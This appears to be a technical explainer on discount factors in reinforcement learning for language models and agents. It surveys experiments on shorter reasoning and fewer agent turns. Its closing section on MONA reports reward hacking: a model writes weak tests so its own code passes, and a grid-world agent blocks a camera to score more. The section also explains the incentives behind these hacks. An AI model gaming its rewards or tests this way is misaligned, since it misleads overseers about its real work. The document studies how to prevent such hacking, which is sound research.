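Let p be the success rate of a policy, T the length of an answer and L the average length of the correct answers. With a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, the return is

J = p · E[γ^(T−1) | correct]

Write γ as 1−ε. For n steps of delay, (1−ε)^n equals 1 − nε plus a remainder of at most ½n(n−1)ε². Averaging over the correct answers gives

J = p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) + R, where |R| ≤ ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)²

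The returns of two policies therefore differ by

(p₁ − p₂) − (1−γ) · [p₁(L₁−1) − p₂(L₂−1)] + a term of order (1−γ)²

As γ approaches 1, the difference in accuracy stays the same while the other terms shrink to zero, so the more accurate policy has the higher discounted return. If both policies are equally accurate, the middle term becomes −(1−γ)·p·(L₁−L₂). The remainder shrinks faster than this term, so the policy with the shorter correct answers has the higher return. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore maximises accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, minimises the average length of correct answers.

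The approximation is less reliable when the remainder R is larger. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, R is at most 0.0008 at γ = 0.99999 but could reach 0.08 at γ = 0.9999. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, R could reach 0.05 even at γ = 0.99999.

### Why the theorem does not give a value for γ

A simple condition shows what the safe range depends on. Suppose that the most accurate policies have a success rate of p and that all others trail by at least Δ. A correct answer keeps at least γ^(H−1) of its reward, so the most accurate policies have a return of at least p·γ^(H−1), and the others have at most p − Δ. Discounting can't make a less accurate policy optimal if

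γ > (1 − Δ/p)^(1/(H−1))

For p = 80% and a margin Δ of one percentage point, γ must exceed 0.9999969 for a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.9999996 for a limit of 32,000. A lower γ may also be safe, because the condition assumes the worst case, in which the accurate policies use every token and the others use almost none.

The margin depends on which policies the model can represent. Adding a fourth policy to the table that is correct 66.5% of the time with 9,000 tokens raises the threshold from 0.999968 to 0.9999985. At γ = 0.99999, which was high enough before, the optimal policy is now half a percentage point less accurate than the best one available. A larger model or a harder set of problems can add policies like this one. Nobody knows in advance the best attainable accuracy or its margin over the next best policy.

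Ayoub and colleagues also derive an explicit bound on how close to 1 the discount factor must be, but it is far too strict to use in practice. For a problem with only five states, one starting point, fixed transitions and rewards of 0 or 1, the bound requires 1−γ to be below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴³. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round such a γ to 1. A language model has far more states, because each text is a separate state and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives more than 16 billion texts of just two tokens.

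### The procedure

Since the theory doesn't supply a value, Ayoub and colleagues find γ by experiment:

1. Train at γ = 1 and tune the other settings for accuracy. They chose the strength of the KL penalty and the update frequency of its reference model this way, then kept the same values for the discounted runs.
2. Multiply the correctness reward by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and add the formatting reward undiscounted. The prompt asks the model to put its reasoning between tags, so the code can count K.
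3. Use a KL penalty to keep the policy near a moving reference, which the code replaces with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. The penalty limits how fast the policy changes. If it changes too fast, the model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.
4. Compare runs that process similar numbers of tokens. Discounted runs write shorter answers, so they may need more answers per prompt to see as much data.
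5. Search for the γ furthest from 1 that still matches the training accuracy of the undiscounted run. A bisection search is enough, since each run shows whether γ should go up or down.

When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed, or dropped zeros from long integers. They also point out that the verl library applies its discount to both correctness and formatting rewards. If the final answer is exempt, a model could move reasoning out of the tagged section to avoid the discount. Logging the lengths of the tagged section and the final answer would reveal this.

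The fourth step makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it also gives the discounted run more answers per prompt. These give the run more chances to find a correct solution and make the group average less noisy, so part of its accuracy may come from the extra samples.

It makes sense to search for γ by bisecting on the logarithm of 1−γ, because a reward's weight depends on how far γ is from 1. Suppose that correct answers average 400 reasoning tokens and the limit is 2,048. A γ of 0.999995 keeps 99% of the reward at the limit, and a γ of 0.9983 keeps half at the average length. These two values can serve as the ends of the search range. The geometric mean of their 1−γ values gives the next γ to try, about 0.9999. Four runs narrow 1−γ down to within a factor of about 1.4.

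Noise can make the search stop at too low a γ. If each run's accuracy is around 80% and is measured on 1,000 answers, a discount that lowers true accuracy by one percentage point will still match or beat the undiscounted run's measured accuracy almost 30% of the time. Repeating runs near the threshold reduces this risk but multiplies the compute needed.

### Results

Ayoub and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with GRPO, with and without a discount. They trained and tested the two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH. The two larger ones, Phi-4 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, learned from part of DeepScaleR, another set of maths problems, and took four other tests:

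| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy, discounted (%) | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 217.6 | 170.1 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125.4 | 108.7 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491.3 | 385.0 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328.4 | 257.7 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
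| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 | −14% |

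The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable, because they average three training runs with ten evaluations each. Answers became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

The large accuracy gains on AMC and AIME are much less certain. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so a gain of 10 points is four problems, and the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 8 points. Averaging over five evaluation seeds doesn't help much, because the models used greedy decoding and should give nearly the same answer each time. The training set also included AMC problems from before 2023. On OLYMPIAD, Phi-4 lost 1.2 points of accuracy and Qwen lost 0.4.

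When Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on GSM8K, lower values reliably shortened answers, but too low a value could make them less accurate. They plot this sweep against 1−γ, but don't say in the text or tables which γ they selected for any of the main results. A developer therefore can't copy their setting and has to repeat the search.

#### How far the results carry over

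The experiments cover short answers. Ayoub and colleagues capped responses at 786 tokens for GSM8K, 2,048 for MATH and 4,096 for DeepScaleR, and no average response length in the table exceeds 1,300 tokens. For models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens, γ must be much closer to 1 to have the same effect on the reward. If correct answers are 50 times as long, 1−γ must be about 50 times smaller.

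The way Ayoub and colleagues selected the discounted runs may also make the discount look better than it is. For each model and dataset, they chose the setting that gave the shortest reasoning among those that matched the undiscounted method's training accuracy. Using training accuracy rather than test scores limits this bias, and they had tuned the other settings for the undiscounted method, which puts the discounted runs at a disadvantage.

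The theorem concerns the length of correct answers, but the tables report the average length of all answers. On MATH, about three quarters of Llama's answers were wrong, so the drop from 328 to 258 tokens must come at least partly from changes in the wrong answers or in the share of answers that were wrong. The discount gives the model no direct reason to shorten wrong answers. They may have become shorter because the model writes in the same style before it is clear whether an answer will be correct.

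If the GRPO code divides by the group's standard deviation, the pressure towards brevity in all-correct groups is almost independent of γ. A value of γ that worked in these GRPO experiments could then have a much weaker effect under PPO.

### Penalties and discounts compared

Ayoub and colleagues compared discounting only with γ = 1, so their experiments can't show whether discounting works better than an explicit length penalty. The case for preferring either method therefore rests mostly on argument rather than experimental evidence.

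Fatemi and colleagues consider a penalty per step the worse choice, for two reasons. First, it can create strong local optima, which are policies that no small change improves although much better ones exist. A model can reduce the penalty immediately by stopping early, but it has to discover a correct solution before it can earn the reward for one. Second, the size of the penalty is hard to set. It has to be large enough to matter without outweighing the reward for a long correct answer, and different problems need answers of different lengths.

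Discounting can create misleading local optima. Suppose a quick guess is right 20% of the time and 8,000 tokens of reasoning raise this to 40%. At γ = 0.9999, guessing has a return of 0.20 and reasoning 0.18, so a model that has learned to guess has no incentive to reason. At γ = 0.99999, reasoning has the higher return, 0.37 compared with 0.20. Discounting does not reward giving up early, however, since a wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

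Their main objection to discounting is that it shortens the horizon. If the necessary reasoning extends beyond it, the reward for a correct answer may be too small to learn from. How serious this is depends on the training method. Suppose a GRPO group has four answers, and only one, which is 32,000 tokens long, is correct. At γ = 0.9999, its reward is only 0.04, but after division by the standard deviation its advantage is 1.73, the same as at γ = 1. The problem appears if one of the other answers is also correct and only 1,000 tokens long. At γ = 0.9999, the long correct answer then has an advantage of −0.51, so training makes it less probable. At γ = 0.99999, its advantage is +0.68.

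#### Other ways to reward brevity

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* treats various shortening methods as rewards that depend on length in different ways, and proposes a step function around a target length. Two earlier methods, both from 2025, use other functions. For its reasoning model Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI gave the answers to each prompt a bonus that falls linearly from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers can receive only the negative part of this bonus. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck's L1 method states a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for each token the answer runs over or under it.

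The following table applies simple versions of these rewards to the same four answers. The settings are invented, apart from the shape of each rule:

| Reward rule | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 4,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, γ = 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 0.0001 per token | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Kimi k1.5, bonus weighted by 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |
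| L1, target 2,000, cost 0.0003 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for correct answers within 2,000 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard limit of 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Kimi rule depends only on how lengths compare within the group, so the rewards for the shortest and longest answers differ by the full bonus even if the answers are three tokens apart. Like discounted GRPO in an all-correct group, it keeps training the model toward shorter answers after the differences in length have become trivial. A target or a hard limit stops doing this once answers fit, which suits a developer with a fixed budget per answer. A discount is better suited to a developer who wants short answers but can't say how long they should be. L1 also lets the user choose the length in each request, but it penalizes correct answers that are shorter than requested.

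Several of these methods may collapse if the pressure to shorten reasoning is too strong. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that length-penalty methods consistently collapsed early in training, and attributes this to their focus on length regardless of the effect on reasoning. Its own method, GRPO-λ, emphasises brevity when the model answers a prompt reliably and accuracy when it doesn't.

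Discounted GRPO already makes this adjustment to some extent, because length has little effect on the advantages until every answer in the group is correct. For example, in a group of eight answers with γ = 0.9999, if only two are correct, with 400 and 600 tokens, their advantages differ by 0.05. If seven are correct, each with one of these two lengths, the difference between a short and a long correct answer is still only about 0.06. If all eight are correct, four with 400 tokens and four with 600, the difference is 2.

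### Shortening without a penalty or a discount

Answers can also become shorter at γ = 1 with no length reward. This happened when Fatemi and colleagues used PPO with λ below 1 on eight solvable problems. The average answer length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These answers were much longer than those in Ayoub and colleagues' experiments. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's average fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens.

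Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for one model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the other, but the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test in science and engineering. Both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points on each of the three maths benchmarks. Fatemi and colleagues chose checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, so other checkpoints might show a different balance between length and accuracy.

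In another experiment, they trained on three sets of four AIME problems that the model initially solved 16%, 25% or 37.5% of the time. Answers became shorter as accuracy rose on every set, with both PPO and GRPO. Shorter answers after lowering γ are therefore weak evidence that the discount shortened them, unless the experiment includes a control run at γ = 1 on the same problems.

### When to introduce the discount

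Fatemi and colleagues recommend training on hard problems first, then shortening answers in a second phase that uses problems the model can solve at least sometimes. Ayoub and colleagues suggest a similar order for future work, with long reasoning first to discover strategies and then shorter reasoning to compress them. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 without the length reward at first, because that reward could slow early learning.

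Suddenly lowering γ during PPO training can make answers longer if λ is below 1, because the critic's predictions are too high until it adjusts. For example, a critic trained at γ = 1 might predict a return of 0.8 at the start of a 5,000-token answer, while the true average return at γ = 0.9999 is about 0.49. Retraining the critic on discounted returns before resuming PPO avoids this problem. GRPO has no critic, so a developer can change γ between updates without this step.

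## Discounting across the turns of an agent's task

An agent may work on a task over several turns, for instance by searching the web, reading the results and searching again before it answers. Each turn takes time and often costs money, so a developer may want fewer of them. But a turn can bring in information that the agent could not get by reasoning longer. A discount that discourages turns may therefore cut wasted turns or ones the agent needs, and published experiments have given conflicting results on which effect is stronger.

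### What counts as a step

Suppose that an agent writes 200 tokens and calls a search tool, which returns 5,000 tokens. The agent writes another 300, opens a page of 1,000 tokens, and then answers in 500. The reward arrives at the end. Its weight at the first token depends on how the code counts delay:

| Delay counted in | Steps to the reward | γ | Share of the reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 6,999 | 0.9999 | 50% |
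| Tokens the model wrote | 999 | 0.9999 | 90% |
| Turns | 2 | 0.95 | 90% |

What discounting discourages depends on what counts as a time step. If tokens of tool output count, training favours tools with short replies, regardless of what the replies contain. If only the model's own tokens count, training favours brief reasoning, and reading a long document adds no discount. If each turn counts as one step, the length of an output doesn't affect the discount, so an agent can raise its return by packing several commands into one turn.

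The policy does not choose the tokens in a tool's reply, so training code usually masks them in the loss, but they can still affect discounting. PPO code computes advantages in a loop that runs backwards through the sequence, and if that loop includes the masked positions, each one multiplies later errors by γλ. AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, which documents a system for training web agents, describes a loop that skips them. Its γ and λ are both 1, so all the tokens the model writes in one step get the same advantage. A developer who lowers either setting in such code should check which positions the loop includes.

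Some of the general arguments for discounting apply better to agents than to single answers. For example, a constant chance of interruption can be realistic. If 2% of users abandon a conversation at every turn, γ = 0.98 per turn describes the task, provided that the training episodes don't already include these departures. Tool replies also add randomness that the model can't control, but with a single terminal reward, noise still doesn't accumulate over the turns.

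### Credit for tasks, turns and tokens

GRPO normally gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, so a search that found the crucial document gets as much credit as one that found nothing.

PPO can give finer credit, and a developer has to choose whether its critic works per token or per turn. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, treat each complete output as one action. The critic makes one prediction V(n) per turn, at the last token of the text that the model responds to. With a terminal reward R after N turns and λ = 0, the advantages are

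γV(n+1) − V(n) for each turn before the last

R − V(N) for the last turn

and all the tokens in an output share its advantage. Li and colleagues argue that a critic learns less accurately per token, because most steps add a single token while a step across a tool's reply adds a whole block of text.

The choice also changes the meaning of λ. If each turn has 300 tokens, a λ of 0.95 per token leaves an error with about 0.00002% of its weight one turn earlier, while a λ of 0.95 per turn leaves it with 63% nine turns earlier. With λ = 0.95, turn-level PPO can therefore carry the final result back through a whole task, while token-level PPO would carry it back only through the last turn. Li and colleagues found that the turn-level version worked better on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. If they used a λ below 1, part of the benefit may come from applying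 it per turn instead of per token.

Token-level PPO can also do well. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it at γ = 1 on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. On games that take four actions to solve, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 88% after PPO, 51% after RLOO and 18% after GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 98%, 97% and 79%, respectively. On longer games, the larger model solved 72%, 47% and 36%, so its lead with PPO over RLOO grew from 1 percentage point to 25 as the task became harder.

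### Fewer guesses in a number game

The main experiment supporting a per-turn discount comes from *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an open-source collection of environments for training agents. In one environment, the agent must find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with REINFORCE. They computed the discounted return from each turn, subtracted the average over all turns in the batch and divided by the standard deviation. Lower values of γ reduced the number of turns to near what they give as the optimum, log₂(50) or about 5.6.

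That figure is only a rough target. Binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range, finds one of the 50 numbers on the first guess, two on the second, four, eight and sixteen on the next three, and the last nineteen on the sixth. It takes 4.86 guesses on average.

If the game pays 1 for the right number, γ = 0.9 makes speed matter much more than γ = 0.999:

| Guesses needed | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
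|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.991 |

In the published transcripts, the agent trained at γ = 0.9 uses binary search. The agent trained at γ = 0.999 repeats an earlier guess and fails to find the number within ten turns. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent's lack of incentive to finish early. But if ten turns is the limit, even an undiscounted agent has a strong incentive to search well, because it gets no reward if it runs out of turns. The discount may therefore have helped the model learn a better strategy, as well as prefer a faster one. For instance, it gives quick successes a higher return than slow ones early in training, when few attempts are systematic.

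Another result in the same paper may show an unwanted effect of the discount. When wrong answers scored −1 instead of 0, the agent overused its search tool on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The same change did not increase its use of a Python tool on mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the choice of rewards, and state that both scorings have the same optimal policy in theory. That is true at γ = 1, which they used for mathematics. For question answering they used γ = 0.9, so an agent that expects to be wrong can raise its return by searching again, which delays the penalty. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so confirming this explanation would require a run on HotpotQA at γ = 1.

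### Whether GRPO can discount turns

Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO can't use such a discount. Developers usually apply GRPO to a task with many turns by treating the whole interaction as a single action. This fixes γ at 1 and gives the agent no incentive to finish quickly, so earlier work tuned the maximum number of turns instead.

The argument holds for the standard formula, but a small change removes the restriction. The developer can discount the terminal reward by the number of turns before comparing the attempts in a group, as Ayoub and colleagues did with the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose four attempts find the hidden number in 5, 6, 7 and 10 turns. At γ = 1, each has an advantage of 0. At γ = 0.9, the advantages are +1.16, +0.50, −0.10 and −1.55, so GRPO favours attempts that take fewer turns. The discount works even though all the turns in an attempt still share one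 advantage and so cannot be credited separately.

Group-based methods can also discount each turn separately. GiGPO (2025) compares turns that start in the same environment state across different attempts, and uses γ = 0.95 by default. Cognition AI trained Kevin-32B, a 2025 model that writes and revises GPU code, using GRPO with a per-turn discount.

*ProCredit* cites both *GEM* and the *Practitioner's Guide* for the claim that a γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. However, the *Practitioner's Guide* bases its case against discounting on an experiment with PPO, which accepts any γ. In a search for good settings on TextWorld, success was 78% at γ = 1 and 66% at γ = 0.99, with the other listed settings equal.

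This comparison provides little evidence about discounting per turn, because γ applied to each token. If the agent writes 200 tokens in a game, a terminal reward is discounted to 14% of its size at the first token. Both figures also come from early in training. Each is based on 100 test games, so the 12-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

### Lower success on AppWorld

The strongest evidence against discounting across turns comes from *ProCredit*, which trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld. In this environment, an agent carries out requests across simulated applications, and automatic tests check the final state.

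The method reruns these tests after every turn. It rewards the turn with half the change in the fraction of tests passed, and adds 1 at the end if the whole task succeeds. In the paper's example, the agent has to change the time of one alarm and disable two others. The returns for a successful attempt, extended here to lower discount factors, are:

| Turn | Action | Reward | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.95 | Return, γ = 0 |
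|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the list of alarms | 0 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 2 | Change the time | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Disable the first alarm | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Disable the second alarm | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Declare the task complete | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At γ = 1, reading the list has the same return as the change that follows it. At γ = 0.95, reading the list has a lower return than the change, although the agent needs the list to make the change.

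#### The cost of an idle turn

*ProCredit* proves a proposition about turns that leave the environment unchanged. Insert such a turn into an attempt, and consider any turn before it. Let D be the discounted value, at that earlier turn, of all the rewards that arrive after the insertion. The idle turn delays each of them by one step, so D becomes γD and the return falls by

(1 − γ) · D

At γ = 0.95, each idle turn therefore reduces the contribution of later rewards to the returns of earlier turns by 5%. If the agent in the example reads the list twice, the return of the first reading falls from 1.27 to 1.20. At γ = 1, the idle turn doesn't change the return.

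The proposition holds later rewards fixed, so it doesn't cover a turn that improves the chance of success. When the only reward comes at the end, the break-even rule for extra tokens also applies to turns. At γ = 0.95, one extra turn has to raise the chance of success from 20% to 21.1%, or from 80% to 84.2%, to break even. Ten extra turns have to raise it by two thirds in relative terms.

#### Results at three model sizes

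The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's normal test set, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO received the same progress rewards and grouped states by the tests they passed.

| Parameters | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

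The gaps at the two larger model sizes are substantial under both methods. At 4 billion parameters, GiGPO has no gap, and ProCredit's three-point gap is not much larger than the variation between its discounted runs. The largest model's results also varied much more across discounted runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, than across runs at γ = 1, where it was 0.9.

The experiment tested only one value of γ below 1, 0.95, which is a steep discount. A terminal reward 30 turns away keeps 21% of its size at that value and would keep 86% at γ = 0.995. A milder discount might have done much less harm.

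#### Shorter attempts at every difficulty

*ProCredit* sorted the test tasks by how often an agent trained with ordinary GRPO solved them, and compared the two discount factors for the smaller models:

| Parameters | Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 (%) | Success, γ = 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| 4 billion | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
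| 4 billion | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 |
| 9 billion | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| 9 billion | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7 | 64.8 |
| 9 billion | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4 | 9.8 |

The paper concludes that discounting lowers success on medium and hard tasks, where it removes turns that the agent needs, and hardly changes success on easy tasks. This is true of the 4-billion-parameter model, but the 9-billion-parameter model also lost 6.6 points on easy tasks. Its losses on medium and hard tasks were larger, and its success on hard tasks fell by half.

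Discounting is supposed to trade some success for speed, but on hard tasks at 9 billion parameters, the loss of success was too large for the speed gained. The undiscounted agent took about seven more turns, which at γ = 0.95 reduces a terminal reward by about 30%. Its 19.4% success rate would then count as roughly 13.5%, still more than the 9.8% of the agent trained with the discount. This comparison is approximate because the turn counts include failed attempts. The undiscounted agent was therefore better on these tasks even when judged by a discounted terminal reward, so training with the discount seems to have done a poor job of maximizing the discounted return.

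### Two objectives in one update

One reason may be that the discounted version of ProCredit optimizes two objectives at once. The method sums two advantage terms. The first compares each attempt's undiscounted total score with the scores of the others in its group. The second is each turn's return minus the average over all turns in the group, and γ affects only this term. *ProCredit* acknowledges that the two terms agree only at γ = 1. Its experiment therefore doesn't test training on a purely discounted return.

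The mixture matters most when every attempt succeeds. Take one successful attempt of 10 turns and another of 30, with a terminal reward of 1 and no progress rewards. At γ = 0.95, the total advantages of their first turns are:

| Group | First turn of the 10-turn success | First turn of the 30-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Only these two attempts | +0.04 | −0.37 |
| These two and a failed attempt of 20 turns | +0.94 | +0.54 |

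When the group includes the failure, the undiscounted part adds 0.71 to the advantage of every turn in both successes, which keeps the advantages of their first turns positive. Without the failure, the undiscounted part is zero, and training makes the opening of the longer success less probable, even if the task needed all 30 turns.

The training data show the same pattern. In groups where all attempts succeeded, *ProCredit* averaged the discounted credit over the turns of each attempt. The shortest attempt had the highest average in 94.1%, 94.2% and 91.9% of the groups at the three model sizes. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1 lowered the shares to 5.0%, 6.3% and 15.5%. Each group had eight attempts, so chance would give about 12.5%.

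These groups nevertheless explain less than half of the lost success. A variant that discounted only the all-success groups, and used γ = 1 elsewhere, completed 71.7%, 73.6% and 74.3% of tasks:

| Parameters | Lost by discounting all-success groups | Lost by also discounting the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | −0.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 9 billion | 4.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 35 billion | 4.3 points | 9.2 points |

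The other groups contain failures, and discounting the turns in them hurt performance at least as much. Discounting these groups reduces the credit for early turns of long successes on tasks the agent is still learning to solve. Restricting the discount to tasks the agent already solves every time is therefore safer than discounting everywhere, but it still lowered the larger models' scores by more than four points.

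### When the shortest solution is also the most reliable

The number game and AppWorld differ in what an extra turn can achieve. In the game, guessing the middle of the range gains the most information, so the fastest strategy is also the surest way to finish within the limit, and a discount can only help. On AppWorld, an agent might use an extra turn to read how a tool works or to check that a change has taken effect. These turns are often unnecessary, but a policy that never takes them fails when something unexpected happens.

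Wang and Ammanabrolu measured how much agents gain from more turns by training them with different limits on the number of actions. On TextWorld games that an ideal player can solve in four actions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 55% with a limit of 6 actions, 73% with 8, 80% with 12 and 88% with 16. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 therefore added 15 percentage points, although they describe the benefit beyond eight actions as small.

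Wang and Ammanabrolu's results show a greater need for turns in software engineering. On SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, raising the limit from 10 to 40 tool calls increased success after training from 3% to 22%. The untrained model stayed at 3% to 4% under every limit, so it had to learn how to use the additional calls. The runs with more calls also had room for more text, 6,000 tokens instead of 3,000, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. They also tested on only 25 tasks. Still, the results suggest that agents on hard tasks need room to test and repair their work.

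The two discounts also differed in strength relative to task length. At γ = 0.9, the first turn of a five-turn game gets 66% of a terminal reward. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a 31-turn AppWorld task gets 21%, and γ would have to be about 0.986 for it to get 66%. Even with identical rewards and methods, the AppWorld discount therefore favored finishing early much more strongly.

Before choosing γ, a developer can test whether extra turns help by training an agent at γ = 1 and then running it on the same tasks under several turn limits, with the limit stated in the prompt. If success on the hard tasks levels off well below the agent's usual number of turns, many of the later turns are probably unnecessary and a mild discount is worth testing. If success keeps rising as the limit increases, a discount is likely to remove turns that the agent needs. Comparing short and long attempts from the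 same run would be misleading, because agents often take more turns on harder tasks.

### Kimi-Researcher and Kevin-32B

Moonshot AI used REINFORCE with a discount per turn to train Kimi-Researcher (2025), an agent that searches the web and writes reports. To encourage shorter, more efficient exploration, Moonshot gave each turn of a correct attempt the final reward multiplied by γ once for every remaining turn. Applying the discount only to correct attempts avoids favoring long failures over short ones. Moonshot's announcement gives neither the value of γ nor a comparison with γ = 1, so readers can't tell how much the shorter searches lowered the agent's success rate.

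Cognition's developers discounted across turns when they trained Kevin-32B. The model writes a program, sees how correct and fast it is, and then revises it. Each version gets a score, and a turn's return is the score of its version plus the discounted scores of later versions. The developers reported that γ = 0.4 worked best.

A γ as low as 0.4 would be useless for an agent rewarded only at the end of its task, since a turn seven steps before the end would get less than 0.2% of the reward. Kevin-32B's turns have immediate scores, so γ only determines how much credit a version gets for later improvements. At 0.4, a poor first draft gets 40% of the next version's score and 16% of the score after that.

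### Cutting the horizon to one turn

A developer can also set the discount between turns to 0 on purpose, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developer did not intend. Some hacks take several turns, because an early action makes a later reward easier to get.

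In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes the program. The reward depends on whether the program passes the model's own tests, so the model can raise its reward by writing weak ones. Suppose that programs pass weak tests 95% of the time and thorough tests 60% of the time. The expected return of the first turn is then 0.95γ for weak tests and 0.60γ for thorough ones. Weak tests have the higher return at every γ above 0, so lowering γ shrinks the incentive to write them but removes it only at γ = 0.

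But γ = 0 also removes the incentive for useful preparation. In the alarm example, reading the list has a return of 0. *MONA* restores this incentive by adding approval, a score that an overseer gives each action based on how promising it looks for the whole task. The overseer may be a person or another model, and the score doesn't depend on what the action later leads to. Training then maximises the immediate reward plus the approval at each turn. The tokens within a turn still get full credit for that turn's result.

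With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model in the programming experiment learned to write tests that were easy to pass, which it did not learn to do with *MONA*. Its measured reward rose under ordinary training while the real quality of its programs declined. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar difference in a simple grid world. The agent there is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode once it sees the box in the hole. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera with one box and pushed in others for more reward, while the *MONA* agent pushed in only one.

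A MONA agent can't use its results to discover a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise. It may therefore do worse than an agent with ordinary training on tasks that require preparation whose value is hard to judge in advance, even when no hack is possible. The approval scores also take work to produce, and they must be good enough to replace the missing credit from later turns. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single turn, which can contain thousands of tokens for a reasoning model.
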